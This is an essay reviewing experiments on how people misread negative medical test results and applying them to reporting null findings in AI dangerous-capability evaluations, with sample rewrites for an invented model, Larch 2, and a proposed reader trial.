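Britain's cervical screening programme required the term "normal" for a smear test that found no problem. In *Women's understanding of a "normal smear test result"*, Marteau, Senior and Sasieni (2001) asked 1,027 women to imagine receiving such a result. Of those who read only that the result was normal, 52% understood that they still had some risk of cervical cancer, compared with 70% of those who also read a sentence saying that the risk was low. Stating the risk in numbers worked no better than describing it in words.

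Twenty years later, Batteux, Bonfield and colleagues (2022) tried something similar with COVID-19 in *Impact of residual risk messaging to reduce false reassurance following test-negative results*. They asked 1,200 UK adults to imagine that they had no symptoms and had taken a lateral flow test, a rapid test that people could do at home. The researchers told everyone that the result was negative, but varied the explanation. Participants then chose one of four statements: "I am not infectious with coronavirus", "I am most likely not infectious", "I am most likely infectious" or "I am infectious". The researchers counted the second as correct.

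| What the message said | Chose "most likely not infectious" | Chose "not infectious" |
|---|---|---|
| "Your coronavirus test result is negative" | 54.3% | 45.3% |
| The same, plus "It's likely you were not infectious when the test was done" | 71.1% | 28.2% |
| Both sentences, plus "But there is still a chance you may be infectious" | 88.7% | 9.6% |
| All three sentences, plus a graphic | 90.7% | 7.7% |

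The National Health Service (NHS) was using the second message at the time. The word "likely" implies that some risk remains, yet more than a quarter of its readers saw no risk. Expressing the same uncertainty as "still a chance you may be" infectious cut that share to about a tenth. This fits Teigen's work on directionality, because "likely you were not" draws attention to the reassuring possibility and "still a chance you may be" to the worrying one.

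Batteux and colleagues compared each message with the NHS one using odds ratios. With the NHS message, 212 people answered correctly and 86 didn't, so the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5. With the extra sentence, 268 answered correctly and 34 didn't, so the odds were about 7.9, or 3.2 times as high. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics gave a ratio of 3.25 (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 6.42). The share of people who answered correctly rose from 71% to 89%, so this ratio doesn't mean that three times as many people understood. The adjusted ratio was 5.16 (2.47 to 10.82) for the version with the graphic and 0.56 (0.34 to 0.95) for the bare result. The version with the graphic was not significantly better than the three sentences alone.

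The test of understanding was fairly easy to pass. For their graphic, the researchers assumed that 1% of the people tested were infected, and that the virus test caught half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, it would miss 50 who were infected and correctly clear 9,801 who weren't, so about 0.5% of those with a negative result would have the virus. People who chose "I am not infectious" were wrong to be certain, but about 99.5% of them would have been right. Those who answered correctly knew only that there was some risk, and might have thought it was 0.5% or 30%.

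The correct answer also resembles the NHS sentence, so some people may have chosen it by matching the words. Batteux and colleagues acknowledge this, but matching the words can't explain the rise from 71% to 89%, because both groups read the NHS sentence.

The adjusted odds of a correct answer were about five times as high for people with a postgraduate degree as for people whose highest qualification was the GCSE, an exam that pupils usually take at 16. Cummings found no such difference by education in her survey about "no evidence" statements. This may be because her passages described how good each search was, while readers of a short test message have to rely on their own knowledge for that.

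Earlier research cited by Batteux and colleagues suggests that comparisons convey residual risk poorly. After a negative cervical screening result, some people read that there was still a risk of cancer, and others read that their risk was lower than the average person's. The odds of understanding that cancer was unlikely or very unlikely were about 5.5 times as high among those who read that there was still a risk. Readers can't tell how high a "lower than average" risk is unless they know the average. Similarly, to interpret "no significant uplift versus prior models", they need to know how much uplift the prior models gave.

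According to NIHR (2024), the British health research funder, the COVID-19 trial led to a change in the message that the testing service sent to everyone in England with a negative lateral flow result. NIHR writes that the new message is "likely to have improved" people's understanding of their remaining risk. That is a reasonable prediction from the experiment, but it isn't a measurement of what real recipients thought.

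People who imagine a result may also read it differently from people who are waiting for one. *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results* found that almost a quarter of women who had received a normal smear result thought it meant they definitely did not have cervical cancer. Batteux and colleagues report that 43% thought so in the earlier experiment, which used imagined results. The gap might mean that real patients are less easily misled, but the two studies used different samples and the women may have read different explanations.

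### Cautious averages and certain readers

In *How do the public interpret COVID-19 swab test results?*, Recchia, Schneider and Freeman (2020) asked people how much risk remained after a test result, rather than just whether any did. They told 1,744 UK adults about John, who felt ill and, in the opinion of a knowledgeable doctor, had a 50-50 chance of having COVID-19. John then took a swab test. Half of the participants learned that it was positive and half that it was negative. They read one of four explanations of what such results mean, or no explanation, and estimated, as a number, the chance that John had the virus.

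The correct answer after a negative result was about a 24% chance of infection, according to a published calculator for interpreting COVID-19 tests. The calculator's figures for positive and negative results match a test that detects about 70% of infections and wrongly gives a positive result to about 5% of uninfected people. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.95, or 0.32, which lowers a 50% chance of infection to 24%. Participants' average estimate was 38%, which would be correct if the test detected only about 40% of infections. None of the explanations significantly changed this average.

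On average, people were less reassured than they should have been. The median estimate was 50%, so at least half of the participants thought that John was no less likely to have COVID-19 than before his test. Across both kinds of result, a quarter of the answers were between 48% and 52%, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". Excluding participants who gave such an answer and were unsure of it lowered the average only slightly, to 37%. Still, some of the apparent caution probably came from people who did not know how to interpret the result.

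The explanations did affect how many people gave extreme answers. The published version of the trial, *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, reports that 19.8% of those who read the official UK text answered either 0% or 100%, compared with 11.8% of those who read no explanation and 5.8% of those who read the official New Zealand text. These figures combine positive and negative results, and an answer of 100% after a positive result was not far wrong. But Recchia and colleagues also found a significant difference between the texts in the share of people who answered 0% after a negative result.

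The trial doesn't support the conclusion that sentences like "we found no evidence of danger" make people too certain. The UK text contained a very similar sentence, "A negative result means the test did not find coronavirus." Recchia and colleagues kept that exact sentence in an experimental text they based on the UK one, and readers of their text gave significantly fewer extreme answers than readers of the UK text. The New Zealand text, whose readers gave the fewest extreme answers of all, also defined a negative result as one where "the virus was not detected in the sample".

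The three texts differed mainly in what other information they gave. The UK text did not mention that a test can miss an infection. It explained when people with a negative result did not need to isolate, and stated that a positive result "means you had coronavirus". The experimental text said that an infected person might test negative because the swab was done at the wrong time, missed the virus or collected too small a sample. The New Zealand text gave the same reasons, warned that tests "don't work as well in the real world" and listed things that a negative test cannot show, such as whether a person is in the early stages of the disease.

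Explaining how the test can fail probably made readers less certain. But Recchia and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't tell which sentences had this effect. The New Zealand text was also the hardest to understand, and its readers were less confident in their own estimates than readers of the UK text (64 out of 100, compared with 70). Some loss of confidence may be good when the right answer is uncertain.

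These results also have limits. The texts came from official websites and were much longer than the message most people get with a test result. Few people who took a swab test at the time would have had a 50% chance of being infected, so the trial doesn't show how people read a negative result when infection was unlikely to begin with.

### Plain words, standard labels and margins of error

Health researchers often describe weak evidence in standard terms from a rating system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, tested whether the public understands these terms better than ordinary language. They wrote summaries of a real study of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. One version described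 the uncertainty in GRADE terms, another described it in plain words, and a third did not state it explicitly. Holst and colleagues suggest, for example, that "not very confident" is easier to understand than "moderate uncertainty". Half of the participants also saw a margin of error.

The team ran the trial in the United States and Norway, with 543 and 452 people in the final analysis. One question was whether participants agreed that "not enough is known to be sure" about the effects of wearing glasses. Compared with no statement, the odds ratio for agreeing was 2.05 with plain words (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.57) and 1.34 with GRADE terms (0.79 to 2.28). The GRADE result is inconclusive because the interval runs from slightly lower odds of agreeing to more than double the odds.

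The effect also differed greatly between the countries included in the combined figure of 2.05. In the United States, plain words raised the share who agreed from 67% to 89%. In Norway, the share rose only from 81% to 82%, probably because most Norwegians already agreed without being told that the evidence was weak.

In one of the harder questions, Holst and colleagues asked how sure people could be about the benefit of glasses, and counted "mixed but more unsure than sure" as correct. Plain words raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 43% to 53% in Norway, though the Norwegian increase was not significant.

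The margin of error helped only a minority. About 27% of people who saw it picked the statement that best matched how precise the result was, compared with under 2% in either country without it. Adding a margin of error to the plain words also made some people too doubtful, as more of them called the evidence "very unsure". An AI report that gave only a confidence interval, such as the one for the Active Site laboratory trial, would probably not help most lay readers judge how much the result should reassure them.

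The question closest to an AI safety finding was whether wearing glasses for this purpose could cause important harms. Neither plain words nor GRADE terms clearly improved people's understanding of how uncertain that was. Only 14% of Norwegians and 31% of Americans gave the answer the researchers had tried to convey. A wording that helps people understand uncertainty about a benefit may therefore help little with uncertainty about a danger.

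### What an admission of uncertainty does to trust

Companies and officials might worry that admitting how limited a test was will make people trust them less. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, found some grounds for this worry in three experiments with 6,489 people in total. In the first, in April 2020, everyone read that an estimated 8 out of every 100 people in the UK who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was "uncertain, because there is disagreement between experts". The later experiments added statements that the quality of the evidence was high, or that nobody knew whether it was high or low.

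People who read that the evidence was weak found the information less trustworthy and relied on it less in their decisions. People who read that its quality was unknown reacted in much the same way. Giving a reason for the rating made no difference. People who read that the evidence was good responded about the same as people who read nothing about its quality.

That last result suggests that readers assume the evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise. It comes close to showing that readers of a bare "no evidence of danger" sentence assume a strong test, but "no significant difference" is itself a null result, and Schneider and colleagues asked about a death rate rather than a failed search. With thousands of participants, though, they would probably have noticed a large difference. If readers of AI safety reports behave the same way, a company will lose trust by admitting that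 its test was weak, but will gain little over saying nothing by describing a strong one.

Whether that loss of trust is harmful depends on how good the evidence was. Schneider and colleagues measured trust in the information, and people should trust information less when the evidence behind it is poor. In the earlier example, a negative result lowered the chance of danger from 20% to 2.6% if the test's sensitivity was 90%, but only to 17.4% if the sensitivity was 20%. A reader who learns that the test was weak and raises their estimate from 2.6% to 17.4% understands the result better, even though they trust it less.

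Treating unknown quality like low quality is harder to justify. Suppose the reader knows only that the test's sensitivity is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. The average is 55%, so a negative result should lower the chance of danger to about 10.6%. A reader who assumes 20% will put it at 17.4%. This may still be sensible if the reader thinks a company with a strong test would have said so.

Admitting that a particular result could be wrong seems to reduce trust less than admitting that the evidence is poor. In the lateral flow trial, people who read "there is still a chance you may be infectious" did not rate the test as significantly less accurate, and they were just as willing to take one in future. People who read the New Zealand text trusted John's result slightly less than those who read the UK text (4.8 versus 5.1 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was barely significant and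 had not appeared in the pilot study. In the glasses trial, Norwegians found the summary less trustworthy when it combined a statement about uncertainty with a margin of error. Americans did not, though people in both countries found plain statements of uncertainty somewhat less helpful.

People who saw the graphic, which showed the lateral flow test missing half of all infections, rated the test as more accurate than the other groups did. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people associate numbers with accuracy. That may be right, but the rating may also have been reasonable, because with so few people infected, the test in the graphic would give about 98.5% of people the correct result. "Accurate" can mean that a test is usually right or that it reliably catches the danger, and when the danger is rare, a test can be usually right and still miss much of it. A developer could truthfully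 call a test of rare dangerous abilities "98% accurate" even if it missed half of the dangerous models.

### Whether people would act differently

The lateral flow messages changed what people understood but not what they expected to do. Participants rated how likely they were to keep their distance, wear a face covering and take other precautions. The average was about 6.4 out of 7 whichever message they read. A reminder to keep following the rules, shown to half of them, made no significant difference either.

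This null result is weak evidence that understanding has no effect on behavior. The researchers ran the trial in March 2021, during a national lockdown, when the law already required many of these precautions. The average was so close to the top of the scale that a better message had little room to raise it.

Other trials did find differences. In the study about John, among participants who learned that he had symptoms but had tested negative, 17.4% of those who read the UK text completely disagreed that he should isolate, compared with 3.8% of those who read the New Zealand text. But readers of the New Zealand text were also told that it was very important to isolate if a health professional asked them to, even after a negative test, so they may have been following that instruction rather than thinking about missed infections. The experimental text reduced extreme estimates of John's risk,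 but its readers were no keener for him to isolate than readers of the UK text.

In Norway, most of the statements about uncertainty reduced the share of people who were likely to wear glasses, or recommend them, during a surge of COVID-19 by 14 to 19 percentage points. In the United States, the share fell by about 21 points, but only when people also saw a margin of error. Holst and colleagues also cite a trial of instructions for home COVID-19 tests, in which 33% of people who read the officially authorised instructions failed to quarantine when they should have, compared with 14% of those who read instructions that the researchers had tested and rewritten.

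People can also be careful without being prompted by the wording. *Engagement With Daily Testing Instead of Self-Isolating in Contacts of Confirmed Cases* describes interviews with people who took real lateral flow tests every day after contact with an infected person. A negative result allowed them to leave home for 24 hours, but they didn't treat it as conclusive, and many limited their activities more than they had before the testing period. They had good reason to think they might be infected, especially if they lived with someone who was.

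### How far the results apply to AI

The five projects counted different things as success, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Wording that did best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marteau and colleagues | Knowing that some risk remains | A sentence saying the risk is low | Imagined result |
| Batteux and colleagues | Knowing that some risk remains | "But there is still a chance you may be infectious" | Says little about how large people thought the risk was |
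| Recchia and colleagues | Estimated risk, from 0% to 100% | New Zealand text, for avoiding extreme answers; none for the average | Long texts that differed in many ways |
| Holst and colleagues | Knowing that the evidence is insufficient | Plain words | Clear effect in only one of two countries |
| Schneider and colleagues | Trust in a claim and use of it | No wording was meant to be best | A death rate, not a negative test |

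The finding most likely to apply to AI is that many people take a bare negative result to mean there is no risk, and that fewer do so when the message states the remaining risk outright. Both the smear test and lateral flow trials found this, even though the tests are quite different. There is also little reason to expect people to be better at inferring the unstated risk from AI tests, which they know much less about. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because about half of the people in the lateral flow trial had taken some kind of COVID-19 test themselves, while very few readers of a system card have ever seen a dangerous-capability evaluation.

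AI testers also lack equivalents of two numbers that Batteux and colleagues used in their graphic, a sensitivity of 50% and an infection rate of 1%. The infection rate is a base rate, which is how common something is in the group a case comes from. Testers can't calculate a base rate for dangerous abilities in models like a new one, because there are few such models and the next one may well be more capable than all of them.

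Without these numbers, testers can't say how much risk remains. Suppose readers' starting estimates of the danger range from 5% to 50%, the test's sensitivity is somewhere between 20% and 90%, and its false-alarm rate is 5%. After a negative result, the chance of danger could be anything from about 0.6% to 46%. The sentence "there is still a chance that the model is dangerous" would be true at either figure. It would correct readers who thought the chance was zero, but it wouldn't help anyone tell a strong test from a weak one.

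Even "most likely not" depends on a base rate. That wording was correct in the lateral flow trial because very few people were infected. If a reader had good reason to think a model was 80% likely to be dangerous, a negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 50% would lower that only to about 68%. A company that wrote "the model most likely does not have this ability" would be relying on its own starting estimate as well as on the test.

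The experiments by Schneider and colleagues may be the better guide for tests of unknown quality, since some of their participants learned only that nobody knew how good the evidence was. Telling readers this about a clean safety result would probably make them more cautious, perhaps too cautious. Explaining why a test might miss something could help them judge the result. The New Zealand text included such an explanation, and *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests* suggests that its own messages might have worked better with one. But Schneider and colleagues found that adding a reason made no difference, so the evidence is mixed.

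A person either has the virus or doesn't, but an AI model can help novices slightly and experts a lot. In an AI safety report, "there is still a chance" could refer to either kind of help, or to what the same model might do next year with better tools. The medical messages also came from health services, and people may react differently when a company makes the same admission about its own product.

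Finally, the medical trials asked about actions participants could easily imagine, such as wearing a mask or staying at home. Most people who read an AI safety report have no obvious precaution to take. Researchers testing a wording would have to ask about other decisions, such as whether a hospital manager would buy the model or whether a legislator would vote to require safeguards. People in those jobs might also respond differently from the online panel members who took part in most of these trials.

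## How to rewrite a null AI safety finding

When an AI safety test finds no evidence of danger, testers usually can't say how much risk remains, but they can say how large an effect the test was likely to detect. The example sentence, "the model did not demonstrate meaningful uplift", leaves this out. The rewrites below add it, using an invented model, Larch 2, and invented trial results.

In the invented trial, 80 science students with no laboratory experience had a day to plan a harmless laboratory procedure. Forty could use Larch 2 and the internet, and the other 40 could use only the internet. Biologists who didn't know which students had used the model judged five plans from the Larch 2 group workable and four from the internet-only group.

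### Rewriting the sentence step by step

The developer should start by naming the test and the version of the model:

> In a trial of 80 novices, 5 of the 40 who used Larch 2 (the released version, with its safety filters off) wrote a workable plan for laboratory work, compared with 4 of the 40 who had only the internet.

The sentence now describes what some people did in one trial, and the counts let readers apply their own standard instead of guessing what "meaningful" meant. It also omits "uplift," which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

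Details of the test can change what a null result means. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test, the same as the earlier o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that the test's designer, SecureBio, later gave both models a harder version that required picking every correct answer. o3 scored 44% on it and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

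Next, the developer should say what size of effect the trial could have detected:

> A trial this small would miss an increase in novices' success from 10% to 20% about three times in four.

Researchers often calculate a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that a trial has a good chance (usually 80%) of finding. For two groups of *n* people with success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, it is roughly the difference that satisfies

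p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

With 40 people in each group and a 10% success rate without the model, *p₂* is about 35%. Larch 2 would have had to more than triple novices' success rate for the trial to be likely to detect the effect. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that Larch 2 doubled the success rate should lower that estimate only to about 17% on learning that the difference was not significant.

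Some AI researchers already report how large an effect their null results could have missed. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a paper on software agents whose tools fail silently, gives minimum detectable effects of about 17 to 23 percentage points for its control studies and warns that their null results "cannot be interpreted as equivalence". *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) says of one of its null results that "we can rule out large strategic effects but not small ones".

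Safety trials are often less clear. In a table of past studies, Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants, no reported statistical methods and the finding "No evidence of uplift". If four participants had the model, four didn't, and each either passed or failed, the difference would have been statistically significant only if everyone in one group passed and everyone in the other failed.

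Tests without human participants need a similar statement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test in which none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer. Assuming the prompts are roughly independent, Kaur calculates that this result divides the odds of a 1% failure rate, rather than 0.5%, by about 14, but divides the odds of a 0.1% rate, rather than 0.05%, by only 1.3. A developer could tell lay readers that its test would almost certainly have caught a failure that happens once in 100 prompts, but would probably have missed one that happens once in 1,000.

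The remaining possibility should then get a sentence of its own, since trials of medical messages found that people often overlook a risk that the wording only implies:

> Larch 2 could still raise a novice's chance of success from 10% to 20%.

Giving the size of the increase should discourage readers from imagining the worst outcome that "could" allows. Both percentages are there because "could double" might describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about hip fractures. A treatment that cuts the risk by 16% prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 of them would otherwise have had one, but 32 if 200 would have.

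The developer should also say what would change its conclusion:

> We will restrict access to Larch 2 if the success rate in a repeat trial of 400 novices is at least five percentage points higher with it than without it.

With 200 people in each group, this rule would detect a rise from 10% to 20% about 92% of the time, and would give a false alarm about 5% of the time if the model made no difference. The developer should choose the rule before it sees the results, when it has less reason to move the limit. Reed and colleagues found no such concrete conditions in any of the three developers' reports they examined from spring 2025, even though they had picked some of the most detailed reports.

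Finally, the rewrite should state the study's limit first. If it opens with "novices did no better with Larch 2", a headline writer can quote that and leave out the limit. This is harder to do with a sentence whose main point is that the trial was too small.

### Versions for different amounts of space

In one sentence, the result might read:

> Our trial of 80 novices was too small to tell whether Larch 2 helps them plan laboratory work.

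This omits the result itself, which is a real loss. But five successes against four tell readers very little, and someone who remembers only that the trial was inconclusive has understood it. With three sentences there is room for the numbers:

> Our trial of 80 novices was too small to tell whether Larch 2 helps them plan laboratory work. Five of the 40 people who used Larch 2 wrote a workable plan, compared with four of the 40 who had only the internet. A trial this small would usually miss an increase in the success rate from 10% to 20%, so Larch 2 could still have an effect of that size.

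A full paragraph can also cover who ran the trial and what it left out:

> Our trial of 80 novices was too small to tell whether Larch 2 helps them plan laboratory work. An outside laboratory ran the trial in August 2026 and was free to publish any result. It tested the version we released, with the safety filters switched off. Five of the 40 people who used Larch 2 and the internet wrote a workable plan, compared with four of the 40 who had only the internet. Larch 2 could still raise a novice's chance of success from 10% to 20%, because a trial this small would miss an increase of that size about three times in four. The trial did not include trained biologists or test whether anyone could carry out the plans. We will repeat it with 400 novices by March 2027, and will restrict access to Larch 2 if the success rate is at least five percentage points higher with it. We will keep the filters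 on until then.

The confidence interval, which runs from about 12 points worse with the model to 17 points better, belongs in a nearby technical table. Specialists need it, but margins of error helped only a minority of lay readers in the trial about wearing glasses.

### When the test was strong

Adding the same warning to every null result would mislead people in the other direction. Suppose the developer had run the planning trial with 2,000 novices. Of the 1,000 with Larch 2, 102 wrote a workable plan, compared with 100 of the 1,000 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference now runs from about 2.4 points worse to 2.8 points better, and the trial would have detected a five-point increase about 92% of the time. A reader who gave a 20% chance to an increase of that size should lower it to 2% or less, whereas the small trial should barely change it. The three-sentence version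 should therefore open with the reassurance:

> In a trial of 2,000 novices, Larch 2 made little or no difference to how well people planned laboratory work. Of the 1,000 who used it, 102 wrote a workable plan, compared with 100 of the 1,000 who had only the internet. The trial would very probably have detected an increase of five percentage points, but it did not cover trained biologists or hands-on work.

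The first sentence can also stand alone if the developer decided beforehand that an increase below five points was too small to matter, then checked that the whole interval fell within that limit. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it for non-significant results in uplift studies. They also recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety.

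Few laboratory trials can be this large. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that most such studies will be too small to have real statistical power, and that researchers will have to combine numbers with qualitative observations. A developer with a small trial can still describe what its testers saw, but it shouldn't use the wording of the 2,000-person trial.

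A strong test doesn't always need many participants, though. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a skilled team would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If that team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to provide as much evidence about failures that happen once in 1,000 prompts. The calculation requires knowing how often the team succeeds against each kind of model, and testers rarely know that.

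A low score on an easy test is reassuring, but testers can't expect one from the best models. Reed and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts on six chemistry and biology tests. The model scored higher on three and plausibly matched the experts on the other three.

### What existing guidance recommends

Health researchers have argued about these sentences for much longer than AI developers have. In an article for the British branch of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, Martin Burton imagines a drug trial with 20 people in each group and one success in each. He tells readers to beware of "we found that the treatment did not work" and to applaud "we did not find any evidence that the treatment worked". If each group had a million people, he would accept that, for practical purposes, the treatment doesn't work.

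Burton's preferred sentence is accurate, but it has the same weakness as the specimen, because readers have to remember that the trial may have been too small. He also thinks his 40-person trial might well have revealed a tripling or quadrupling of success, but with a 5% baseline success rate, it would usually have missed even a quadrupling. Even an expert explaining this problem can overestimate what a small trial would detect, so lay readers need to see the figure.

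According to Santesso and colleagues, an earlier edition of Cochrane's handbook warned review authors about the phrases "evidence of no effect" and "no evidence of effect" because people often misuse them. Their own guidance for the GRADE rating system provides standard sentences that convey both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. When the effect is trivial or absent, review authors write that the treatment "results in little to no difference" if certainty is high. They add "probably" or "likely" if certainty is moderate, and "may" if it is low. If it is very low, they can write that "the evidence is very uncertain about the effect".

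The high-certainty phrase suits the trial of 2,000 people, and the very-low-certainty phrase suits the trial of 80. The low-certainty phrase is riskier in a safety report because authors describe the size of the effect using the best estimate and ignore the width of the interval. In one example from the guidance, a 1-point change in quality of life is important, and the best estimate is that a treatment improves it by 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3. The guidance recommends writing that the treatment "may have little to no effect", even though the data allow a benefit more than twice the important size. The same method could turn the result of the small Larch 2 trial into "Larch 2 may make little to no difference", which directs attention to the comforting possibility.

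Santesso and colleagues asked 110 people whether they found draft sentences acceptable. Of those surveyed, 72% were specialists in research methods and only 13% described themselves mainly as readers of reviews. "Little to no difference" was unacceptable to 20%, and "does not reduce" to between 35% and 40%. The GRADE Working Group (2020) describes the language as simple enough for consumer material, which may be true, but the survey didn't test that. In the later trial about glasses, GRADE terms had no clear advantage over saying nothing about uncertainty.

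Guidelines for plain-language summaries, the short versions of studies written for the public, also have weak support. Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues (2022), in *Plain language summaries*, reviewed 90 articles, including 17 sets of guidelines, and found no empirical evidence for most of the recommendations. Only eight studies compared different forms of summary. Recommended lengths range from 50 words at one sports psychology journal to 700 at Cochrane. The three-sentence version of the small trial, at about 70 words, would be too long for that journal.

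*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for AI. It contains 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, several of which apply directly to null results. Developers should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, and whether they chose those scores in advance. They should also identify the version tested, describe how they tried to elicit its full ability, give a measure of uncertainty and say what results would have changed their conclusion. In one sample answer, a score below 60%, the level of human novices on a fairly easy test, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability.

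A developer that followed STREAM would give specialists nearly everything they need to rewrite the specimen sentence. But STREAM covers how well developers report a test, not how good the test was, and it offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts, and five people checked whether its criteria produced consistent scores. This work shows whether reviewers can use the checklist, but not what a member of the public would conclude from a report that passes it.

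| Guidance | Advice on null results | Evidence from lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Burton, for Cochrane UK | Say that the study found no evidence of an effect, unless a very large body of evidence shows none | None given |
| Santesso and colleagues (GRADE) | Combine the size of the effect with the certainty of the evidence | Survey mostly of specialists; later trial of GRADE terms inconclusive |
| Plain-language guidelines reviewed by Stoll and colleagues | Varies | Little for most recommendations |
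| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | State scores that would rule out an ability, uncertainty and what would change the conclusion | Expert consultation and scoring checks only |

### When a true sentence can be misleading

Under long-standing American consumer law, a company can deceive people without writing anything false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, considers the net impression a claim leaves on reasonable consumers. It can find an advertisement deceptive because of what it implies or omits, and small print may not correct a misleading headline. If the implied claim isn't obvious, the FTC can use surveys that ask consumers what they took the advertisement to mean.

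The result of that test would depend on how many reasonable readers took the specimen sentence to mean that the model can't help novices, which a survey could measure. It is less clear whether the FTC would treat a system card as marketing, since companies write cards partly for specialists. A sales page that quotes the card would be a more obvious target.

California has a rule specifically about AI in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53. A developer of the most advanced models "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how it manages that risk. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A claim about a model's help with biological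 weapons could easily fall under this rule.

The California Legislature exempted developers' good-faith statements if they were "reasonable under the circumstances". A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The section contains no reference to net impressions or surveys and no rule about whose understanding counts, so a court might not apply anything like the FTC's test. But if a developer had calculated that its trial would miss a doubling three times in four and left that out, it would probably find it harder to argue that the specimen sentence alone was reasonable.

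Such a rule could also tempt companies to say less about danger. California limits this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. It doesn't require them to say how likely a test was to miss something.

Writers can catch some misleading sentences with a simpler check. *Heuristic*, an online forum post about the early advice on COVID-19, suggests replacing "no evidence" with "no reason" and seeing whether the sentence still seems true. There may be no rigorous study showing that holding on to a plane's tail during takeoff is dangerous, but there are plenty of reasons to think it is. A developer whose model answers expert biology questions correctly can't honestly write that there is "no reason" to think it helps novices. *Heuristic* acknowledges that there is no evidence the check works.

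### Objections to the rewrites

Probably the most serious objection is that readers will learn to skip "could still" if every system card contains it. Santesso and colleagues warn that applying their phrases automatically could produce a list of monotonous statements. Specific figures help, because "would miss an increase from 10% to 20% about three times in four" would be false if copied into a report on a different trial. The warning also won't appear in every card, because a strong test gets a different opening sentence. People who read many cards might still stop noticing the figures, and only an experiment with repeated exposure could show whether they do.

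The rewrites might also frighten people. Someone could read that Larch 2 "could still raise a novice's chance of success" and conclude that it does, or forget that planning a harmless procedure is a long way from making a weapon. This risk is a good reason to give the percentages and describe the task, but not to leave out the possibility that the model helps. Some extra concern is appropriate if readers previously thought a trial of 80 people had settled the matter.

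Some details would help attackers, such as exact questions about a pathogen or the tricks that got past a model's filters, but none of the rewrites needs them. The number of participants and the smallest detectable effect don't explain how to carry out an attack. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish its confirmation. SB 53 allows redactions for public safety, but developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the safety concern permits.

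Journalists may still keep the least informative part. A reporter who leads with the second sentence of the three-sentence version could write the headline "Larch 2 no better than Google, trial finds." The developer can't prevent this, but it can use the one-sentence version as the title of its press release, since news stories tend to repeat the claims in press releases.

### A trial of the rewrites

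Researchers could test all of this fairly cheaply online by randomly assigning adults to eight groups. One group would read only a description of Larch 2 and of what the developer wanted to find out. A second group would also read the specimen sentence. Each of the other six would read the description and either the one-sentence, three-sentence or full-paragraph rewrite, for either the trial of 80 people or the trial of 2,000. The model, task and developer would be the same for every group.

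Participants would first write a headline of up to 12 words for what they had read. Coders who didn't know which version each person saw would record whether the headline kept the limit, dropped it or turned the result into a claim that the model is safe. Participants would then estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that Larch 2 substantially helps novices. They would also say how worried they were, how much they trusted the developer and whether they would support releasing the model without extra safeguards.

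To check accuracy, the researchers would then tell everyone that, before the trial, experts had given a 20% chance that Larch 2 doubles novices' success and an 80% chance that it makes no difference, and ask them to estimate the chance of a doubling. The right answer is 20% for people who read about no trial, between about 12% and 17% for those who read about the small trial (depending on how much of the data they use), and close to zero for those who read about the large one. There is no single right answer for people who read the specimen sentence, but their estimates would show whether they assumed a strong test.

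The main outcome should be the gap in estimates between people who read about the small trial and those who read about the large one, at each length. A wording that makes both groups equally more cautious would leave that gap unchanged, so it wouldn't count as a success. If individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of 28 points, 660 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting a five-point gap, before any correction for making three comparisons. The study would need about 5,300 people in all, fewer than Schneider and colleagues recruited for their experiments on uncertainty.

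Before the study, the researchers should register two requirements for a rewrite to pass. Readers of the small-trial version should give estimates at least 10 points higher than readers of the large-trial version, and readers of the large-trial version should be at most slightly more worried than readers of the specimen sentence. A follow-up could show people six system cards in a row to see whether they still notice the limit in the last one. Another could test the versions on journalists and legislative staff, who would be harder to recruit but whose headlines and briefings reach many more people.
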